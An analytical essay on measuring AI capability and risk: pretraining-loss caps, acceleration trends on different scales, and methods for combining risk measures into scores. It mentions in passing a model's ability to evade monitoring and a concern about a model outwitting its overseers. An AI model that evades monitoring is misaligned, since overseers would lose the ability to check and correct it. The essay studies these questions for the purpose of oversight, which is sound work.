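A company that promises not to train a model with a loss below 0.80 has also promised not to train one with a perplexity below 2.23, because both limits rule out the same models.

A limit on the pace of progress depends on the scale used to measure capability. If the time horizon of a company's models doubles every four months, progress measured in hours also becomes twice as fast every four months, but on a logarithmic scale its pace stays constant. A company that promises to pause when progress becomes twice as fast therefore has to specify the scale.

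Trends have the advantage of being less sensitive to systematic errors in the human task times. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that such an error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the task times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. This would badly misplace a limit of 40 hours, but not a limit on the doubling time.

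Forecasting when a model will reach a level is harder. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows four curves that fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts.

### OpenAI's loss on other scales

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 with his proposal, measured on code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

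The table recalculates this ratio on other scales as an illustration. It assumes that the loss was 0.88 at the break and follows the two lines from four years before the break to nine months after it. The last two rows use the logarithm of the excess loss, which is the loss minus a floor. Part of any text is unpredictable, so there must be a floor. Nobody knows its value for OpenAI's code, so the table uses invented values of 0.5 and 0.7.

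| Scale | Average fall per year before | Average fall per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.055 | 0.355 | 6.4 |
| Log excess loss, floor at 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.491 | 9.4 |
| Log excess loss, floor at 0.7 | 0.100 | 1.400 | 14.1 |

Progress speeds up on every scale in the table, by a factor that ranges from 6 to 14. The factor is larger when the floor is higher, because each further reduction in loss counts for more when less loss remains above the floor.

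These are averages over whole periods. At the break, the ratio is 7.1 in every row. A smooth conversion $f$ multiplies the slope of the loss by $f'(L)$, and $L$ is the same just before and just after the break, so both slopes are multiplied by the same factor. A smooth conversion can therefore create or remove a gradual acceleration, but not a sudden one. Straightening OpenAI's curve would require a scale that bends at 0.88, so that differences above 0.88 count seven times as much as differences below it, and a reason for putting the bend there.

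With only 13 models, it is hard to tell a sudden break from a fast but gradual bend. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Even if the break is real, the faster pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. On this account, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up.

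### Anthropic's index and AI-driven acceleration

If AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, capabilities should improve faster. Anthropic looks for this acceleration in the slope of its own version of the ECI. The online notes *Epoch AI* describe how Anthropic adopted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index covers about 300 models, but the internal and public data overlap so little that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic began including the index in the reports that accompany its models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

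Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores of its best models over time and compares its slope with that of later progress. The line through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above it. Anthropic considered that difference within the normal error, and Opus 4.7 did not directly affect the slope comparison because it scored lower than Mythos Preview.

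The index's unit and zero cancel out of a ratio of slopes, but the ratio still depends on the assumed curve, the mix of benchmarks, and which models and dates go into each line. Suppose a company gains 14 points in a normal year, and one year an unusually good model adds a one-off 6. A line across that year rises by 20 points, which looks like a 43% faster pace even if progress then returns to 14 points a year.

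METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on evidence that METR examined inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as concluding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

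METR's graph of the index can still be redrawn. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data also fit a one-off jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

The cause is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much with research. Both companies may have sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards a model for solving problems), with Anthropic doing so later. Even a perfect scale could not show whether AI agents or this training caused Anthropic's speedup, because both explanations predict the same slope.

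### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Saying that AI is speeding up requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. The y-axis essay makes the more basic objection that no existing measure provides one.

A capability scale depends on converting test results into a measure of ability at the test, and then converting that measure into the capability people care about. The second conversion can fail even when the first works perfectly. Suppose one student answers 60% of the questions on a maths test correctly and another answers 40%. The first student's odds of a correct answer are 6 to 4 and the second's are 4 to 6, so the first has 2.25 times the odds. This is a valid ratio of odds, but it doesn't mean that the first student is 2.25 times as good at maths.

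One of the essay's examples is time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 doublings from one second to 293 minutes.

The essay argues for logarithms because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder. A question from a doctoral exam might take a non-mathematician weeks and a doctoral student an hour, though the student isn't hundreds of times more capable. If time does grow this way, the exponential growth of time horizons reflects how long people take on hard tasks more than it reflects AI. Fithian's result suggests that the logarithmic scale isn't evenly spaced either.

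This argument is persuasive about capability in the sense of intelligence, though it relies on intuitions about how big a step between two versions could be. But according to the essay, hours may be the better scale for AI's economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour. A regulator worried about jobs might reasonably choose a different scale from one worried about a model outwitting its overseers.

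### Whether similar breaks confirm each other

One reply is that different measures show the same acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data:

| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Yes |
| Index built from maths benchmarks | Yes |
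| Index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test | No |

Two straight lines fit the first three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier ones. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon in October 2024.

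The y-axis essay argues that the tests could have produced these breaks. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their scores rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as those of older benchmarks. Reasoning models are particularly good at these tests, so adding them may have tilted the ECI towards those models' strengths.

The tasks in METR's suite also change in kind as they get harder. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions, while most of the rest need many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A small gain in reliability therefore makes a big difference on long tasks, and steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved on from single actions. A change in the kind of task can thus put a bend in a scale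 that no smooth conversion could produce.

The three positive results are weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because they all rely heavily on maths or programming and all use the same kind of logistic curve. The exception, WeirdML, is inconclusive. Epoch suggests that it showed no acceleration because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The essay suggests instead that the reason is that WeirdML is a single test without a seam. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

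According to Mowshowitz, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period that includes the 2024 break in the other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, while the ECI and METR's capability index did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

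The evidence supports a change in maths and programming in 2024, when companies began training models specifically on problems with checkable answers. It doesn't establish that progress in general capability sped up by 90%, or by any other figure. Epoch cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Loss has some advantages as a basis for limits. A company can calculate it without choosing a set of benchmarks, and it doesn't hit a ceiling the way test scores do when models get every question right. Unlike computing power, it also reflects improvements in how efficiently companies use their computers.

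Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the drawbacks are that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, that changes in training or test format can move the number, and that a cap could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

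Kaplan also warned against comparing the two companies' values. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI does not mean the same thing as a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Even that comparison assumes a roughly linear relation between losses on the two sets of code. A company could still set a limit for itself if it kept the same test text and tokenizer.

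Kaplan's strongest evidence is a comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's index, here as oaoage reports it:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

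The last two rows of the table are worse for the proposal because loss ranks the models in the wrong order. A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on capability. Changing the spacing of the scale can't fix this, because every strictly increasing conversion of loss would stop and allow the same models. The capability score also depends on assumptions, but changing the assumed curve is unlikely to reverse a 12-point gap.

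This objection applies less to Pachocki's proposal than to a cap on loss alone. As Kaplan describes it, the proposal would base limits on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan's alternative also uses several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two seem to disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

### Capability growth at a fixed perplexity

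Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post from November 2026, estimated how much a cap would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times (\text{log-perplexity}) + c \times (\text{release date})$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly rise in capability among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace remained when perplexity was held constant (interval 35% to 75%). At these rates, a gain of 20 points would take about 2.9 years under a cap instead of 1.5.

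Ivanov adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens. He also found that it made little difference whether he calculated perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers critics who object that OpenAI measures loss only on code, which recent models are trained on more heavily.

He concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies, which he is unsure about. Under a real cap, companies would move researchers and computers from pretraining to work the cap didn't limit, so progress could continue at well over half its uncapped speed. The 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would take more than two years at Ivanov's rate, but OpenAI released the two models about seven months apart. That gain came with the introduction of reasoning models, and a similar breakthrough under a cap would not show up in the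 perplexity.

Companies might also raise a model's perplexity without making it less capable. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. It would therefore satisfy every cap, no matter how capable it was.

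## When a single number is enough, and what to report when it is not

In the extreme example of the model that never writes the letter Z, the single number fails because it measures the wrong thing. In principle, a single score between 0 and 1 can contain everything an overseer needs to choose between systems.

### Any consistent ranking fits between 0 and 1

An overseer who can rank a list of cases by risk, with ties allowed but no cycles, can number them from 0 for the safest to 1 for the riskiest.

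Rates and durations can take infinitely many values, so a ranking of them must meet more conditions before single numbers can represent it. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that numbers can represent such a ranking if it is complete (the overseer can compare any two cases), transitive (it has no cycles) and continuous (a small enough change in the measurements never reverses a strict preference). These numbers may have no upper or lower limit, but the logistic function maps them to values between 0 and 1 without changing their order.

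Without continuity, the score may not exist. Consider an overseer who always prefers the system with the lower probability of catastrophe and looks at cost only to break ties. At each probability, a cheap system and an expensive one need different scores, with a gap between them. The gaps for different probabilities can't overlap, so each must contain a different rational number. But there are more probabilities than rational numbers, so no such score exists. In practice, rounding the probability removes the problem. If the probability $p$ has three decimals and the cost $c$ is at least 0 and below 1, then $(1000p + c)/1001$ gives exactly the ranking this overseer wants, with lower scores being better.

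### Utility as a score

Ranking outcomes isn't enough when they are uncertain, because the overseer also has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of a nuisance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility makes this comparison possible and gives a score between 0 and 1 a precise meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example about holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between going to Bangkok and taking a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok scores 0.75.

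The same method works for harm. Let 0 stand for an agent's task going well and 1 for the worst outcome it could cause, say the deletion of a company's database. If the overseer considers a guaranteed leak of the customer list as bad as a 5% chance of deletion, the leak scores 0.05. An action with a 10% chance of a leak and a 1% chance of deletion scores $0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.015$. This is worse than an action with a 20% chance of a leak, which scores 0.01.

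Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that utilities of this kind exist for anyone whose preferences among gambles are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Continuity here means that some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. A utility $u$ then converts to a harm score without loss:

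$$s = \frac{u_{\text{best}} - u}{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}}$$

The formula preserves the relative sizes of all differences, and utilities contain no other information.

A linear formula can put harm on a scale from 0 to 1 only if there is a worst outcome. If harm is the number of deaths $n$, with no upper limit, the curve $n/(1+n)$ stays between 0 and 1. But it scores one certain death at 0.5 and a 10% chance of 99 deaths at 0.099, even though the expected number of deaths is almost ten times as high in the second case. Another option is a linear scale where 1 means eight billion deaths, roughly the world's population. One death would then score 0.000000000125, which is awkward to read but loses no information unless someone rounds it.

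### Scores with no ranking behind them

Both theorems start from preferences that somebody already has. Designers of risk scores usually start with goalposts, weights and a formula instead, and accept whatever ranking results. In the earlier average of compliance and task length, one percentage point of compliance counted as much as 1.6 hours of task length only because of the goalposts. This unstated trade-off rate causes the damage, and a scale from 0 to 500 would have the same problem.

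Even an overseer with a consistent ranking may not be able to write it as a weighted sum. Debreu proved in 1960 that a continuous ranking can be written as a sum, with one term for each quantity, if at least three quantities matter and every group of them is independent of the rest. A group is independent if the ranking of cases that differ only within it doesn't depend on the values outside it. The SARS ratings for agent skills probably don't meet this condition, since irreversibility may matter only if somebody can hijack the skill.

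### Whose utility function?

Overseers may not have the preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should be able to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. An overseer could be equally unsure how to compare a privacy breach with a biased hiring tool. If they were forced to choose between them, their choice wouldn't show that they judged one to be worse. Many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require such a judgement. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that people be able to fill the gaps in their preferences without contradicting themselves.

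Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity, the assumption that any benefit can justify a small enough chance of any harm. An overseer might insist that no benefit can justify any chance of helping someone build a biological weapon. But nearly every release of a capable model carries some such chance, so this rule would forbid nearly every release. Many people say they would never risk their lives for \$10, yet they would cross a street to pick up a \$10 bill. Overseers who say "never" probably also accept some tiny probability, which would be easier to check if they stated it.

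Independence has a famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain \$2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$$

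and the second implies the opposite, so no utilities fit both. An overseer with similar attitudes would pay more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 67% to 66%. Some philosophers see nothing irrational in this. One can restore consistency by counting regret as part of the outcome, but the score then needs a separate entry for getting nothing when one could have had \$2,400 for certain.

Even if each person's preferences are perfectly consistent, the people affected by an AI system will have different ones. Two people can agree about every gamble and still differ in how much they care, so their utilities have no common unit. Suppose a company scores harm to itself from 0 to 1, where 1 is bankruptcy, and harm to the public from 0 to 1, where 1 is a disaster. Delaying a release scores 0.10 for the company and 0 for the public, while releasing on time scores 0 for the company and 0.02 for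 the public. Releasing on time has the lower total, so it looks better. But if the disaster is ten times as bad as the bankruptcy, the public's 0.02 becomes 0.20 on the company's scale, and delay is better. Neither utility function contains that factor of ten, so somebody has to choose it. If the company does, the public has good reason to ask what factor it chose.

### Practical arguments for one number

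Separate thresholds can produce a single decision, such as blocking a plan, so the need for one decision is not a reason to combine quantities into one number. A better argument for a single number is that overseers make trade-offs whether or not they write them down, and unwritten ones may form a cycle. A buyer who compares AI suppliers on whatever feature stands out might prefer B to A for price, C to B for safety, and A to C for speed. If each switch costs \$1,000, a buyer who starts with A and acts on all three preferences spends \$3,000 to return to A. Ranking suppliers by a fixed score prevents this.

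A formula also treats the same inputs the same way every time, while people get tired or notice different things on different days. This consistency is an advantage, though Allais's choices are weak evidence for it because they concern gambles with money, not reviewers reading several risk figures. A consistent formula can still be inaccurate, and if it gets one case wrong, it will get every similar case wrong.

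Finally, an auditor can recompute a score, but only with the raw measurements and the formula, which would let the auditor check separate thresholds just as easily. If the inputs come from a judge model, as AURA's do, the auditor can confirm the average but not the 0.80 for consent that went into it.

One number is enough if all the harms have an accepted common unit, as financial losses do, and nobody disputes whose losses count. It is usually enough for a review queue, where only the order matters and a mistake wastes a few minutes. It also does little harm when the components nearly always give the same ranking. In other cases, an overseer can avoid choosing a trade-off rate or show how much the result depends on it. The table applies several methods to models A and B from the earlier example. Model A complies with 2% of harmful requests and finishes 8-hour tasks, while B complies with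 6% and finishes 4-hour tasks.

| Method | Result | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with goalposts of 10% and 16 hours | B is riskier, 0.425 to 0.35 | A complete order | Hides the trade-off rate |
| Separate thresholds at 5% and 10 hours | Stop B, allow A | Raw units | Doesn't rank the models it allows |
| The same average, with a veto at 5% | Stop B, score A at 0.35 | An order among the models that pass | Treats 4.9% and 5.0% as very different |
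| Partial ranking | No verdict | Only comparisons that no trade-off rate reverses | Somebody still has to decide |
| Sensitivity analysis with nine methods | B is riskier in six | How far the result depends on the method | Depends on which methods one includes |

### Separate thresholds

A threshold in raw units is easy to debate. An outsider can object that complying with 5% of harmful requests is too much, but hardly anyone can say whether a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is too high.

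But thresholds ignore how measures add up. With the limits in the table, a model at 4.9% and 9.9 hours passes, although it complies nearly as often as B and finishes tasks more than twice as long. False alarms also accumulate. If ten thresholds each independently flag 1% of safe systems by chance, an overseer who acts whenever any threshold is crossed will flag nearly 10% of safe systems.

### Vetoes, ceilings and floors

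A veto keeps the score but overrides it when one measure is bad enough. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, rate systems on eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight. They convert each measurement to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), and add three overrides:

| Measurement | Override | Reading on the other side of the cut |
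|---|---|---|
| Share of an agent's actions that break a safety rule | At 20% or more, the safety dimension gets 0 and the system is flagged as unsuitable for deployment | Just under 20% is band 2, "adequate" |
| Share of high-impact actions for which the agent gets confirmation | Below 80%, the oversight dimension gets at most 1 | 80% is band 4, "excellent" |
| Share of a benchmark's questions found in the training data | At 40% or more, the benchmark doesn't count | Just under 40%, it counts |

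With a cutoff at 20%, an agent that breaks a safety rule in 199 of 1,000 actions is "adequate", and one that does so in 200 is "unacceptable". Rates of 20% and 90% are both "unacceptable". A developer whose agent is at 21% has a strong incentive to improve it slightly, but reducing an agent's rate from 35% to 25% doesn't change its band.

Chance can put a system on the wrong side of a 20% veto threshold. In a test of 500 independent actions, an agent with a true rate of 18% would reach the threshold about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 22% would avoid the veto about as often. Raza and colleagues require a confidence interval with every score. They also want independent evaluators to repeat 2% of the evaluations, with extra attention to systems near a veto. An overseer could also require a longer test whenever the interval includes the threshold.

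An average can hide a failure even with the caps. With equal weights, a system with 0 for safety and 4 for the other seven dimensions would average 3.5, halfway between "good" and "excellent". The deployment flag guards against this, but the oversight cap has no such flag, and a system with 1 for oversight and 4 elsewhere would average 3.6. Raza and colleagues reduce this risk by reporting all eight bands instead of an average. If a decision needs a summary, its users must declare and justify the weights before scoring.

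The bands also use the same cutoffs for measures with very different stakes. An agent that stops cleanly on 80% of stop commands gets the top band, as does one that completes 80% of its tasks, though few overseers would call the first result excellent. Raza and colleagues say these default cutoffs still need calibrating for particular uses.

Floors work like vetoes on every component, since a score below any one of them means failing. Mushkani recommends that buyers set floors for each part of the AI Pluralism Index, for the overall score, and for the share of indicators with evidence. The last of these stops a producer from passing because of a few well-documented practices. With a floor of 0.4 for each part, a producer scoring 0.39, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 fails, while one scoring 0.4 on every part passes. Like other thresholds, floors are safer in raw units.

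A single number can include a veto. If $s$ is a safety score from 0 to 1, systems that fail the veto could get $s/2$ and systems that pass could get $(1+s)/2$. Every system that passes then ranks above every system that fails, except for a possible tie at 0.5, and the order within each group stays the same. Readers need to know that 0.5 separates the systems that fail from those that pass.

### Partial rankings

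A partial ranking orders two cases only when every reasonable method agrees on their order. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that one case scores at least as high as another under all possible weights exactly when it scores at least as high on every component.

This test uses only the order within each component, so it works even for ordinal ratings on unrelated scales. A model that complied with 1% of harmful requests and finished 3-hour tasks would be less risky than both A and B, whatever the goalposts and weights.

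The size of a lead doesn't show whether it would hold under different weights. In the HDI data for 2004, Australia led Sweden by 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same amount, but only Australia's lead held under all weights.

With many components, the test rarely ranks one system above another. If eight unrelated measures each favour one of two systems at random, the chance that all eight agree is 1 in 128. An overseer can rank more pairs by ruling out unreasonable trade-off rates. B is riskier than A on an average whenever a percentage point of compliance counts for more than an hour of task length. B is therefore riskier if experts agree that a point is worth between 1.5 and 3 hours, but there is still no verdict if they agree only on a range from half an hour to 2 hours. The overseer then needs a default, because the consequences of having no verdict depend heavily on whether a model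 stays in use until somebody objects or stays out of use until somebody approves it.

A cautious overseer might instead compare systems using the weights that give each one its lowest score. This always gives an answer, but it can miss an obvious difference. Suppose one system has safety scores of 2, 3 and 3 on three components, and another has 2, 4 and 4. Each system's lowest score comes from putting all the weight on the first component, so both get 2. The partial ranking puts the second system first, since it is at least as safe on every component and safer on two.

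### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis keeps the score and shows how much it depends on the way it was built. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola applied it to composite indices in 2005. According to Foster and colleagues, analysts using this approach recalculate the index many times with random combinations of indicators, normalisation, weights and aggregation rule, and report the spread of results. The OECD and JRC handbook also recommends such checks. Mushkani plans to recalculate his index with each part left out in turn and with different weights, and to report how closely the rankings agree.

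The three sets of goalposts and three aggregation rules in the earlier example give nine ways to score models A and B. B is rated riskier in six of them. A's score ranges from 0.28 to 1.00 and B's from 0.21 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, an overseer would act on A in three of the nine and on B in five.

One can also calculate how much each choice contributes. If $Y$ is the result and $X$ one of the choices, the share of the variance due to $X$ alone is

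$$S_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The goalposts alone account for 30% of the variance in the gap between B's score and A's, and the aggregation rule alone accounts for 3%. The other 67% comes from how the two interact. For example, moving the task goalpost from 16 hours to 8 reverses the order of A and B under the average but not under the geometric mean. An analyst who changed one choice at a time from a single starting point could miss much of this interaction.

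Someone has to choose which methods to include, so "six out of nine" doesn't mean there is a 67% probability that B is riskier. Adding silly methods could make any ranking look fragile, and leaving out methods that contradict it could make it look robust. Random weights aren't neutral either, because the result still depends on the goalpost. If every split of the weight is equally likely, B has the higher average in 62% of draws with the 16-hour goalpost and 44% with the 8-hour one.

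### What to report with a score

Raza and colleagues ask evaluators to submit the original measurements with each profile, along with the test settings, confidence intervals, checks for leaked questions and the version of any comparison group. Reports of a composite score should also include its goalposts and trade-off rates. The table shows a fictional report for model B.

| What to report | Example |
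|---|---|
| Raw values, units and sample sizes | Complied with 60 of 1,000 harmful requests; finishes 4-hour tasks |
| Conversion formula, goalposts and clipping | Linear, from 0 to 10% and from 0 to 16 hours; no values clipped |
| Versions of the tests, reference data and any judge model | Request set 3, task set 2, judge model of 1 June |
| Missing results and how they count | None missing; a missing answer would count as compliance |
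| Aggregation rule and weights, and who chose them when | Average with equal weights, chosen by the safety team before testing |
| Trade-off rates in raw units | One percentage point of compliance counts as much as 1.6 hours |
| Thresholds and vetoes in raw units | Review at 0.5, which is 7.5% compliance for a model with 4-hour tasks; no vetoes |
| Score and uncertainty | 0.425, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.51 from the compliance test alone |
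| Results under other reasonable methods | 0.21 to 0.60 across nine methods, and at least 0.5 in five of them |
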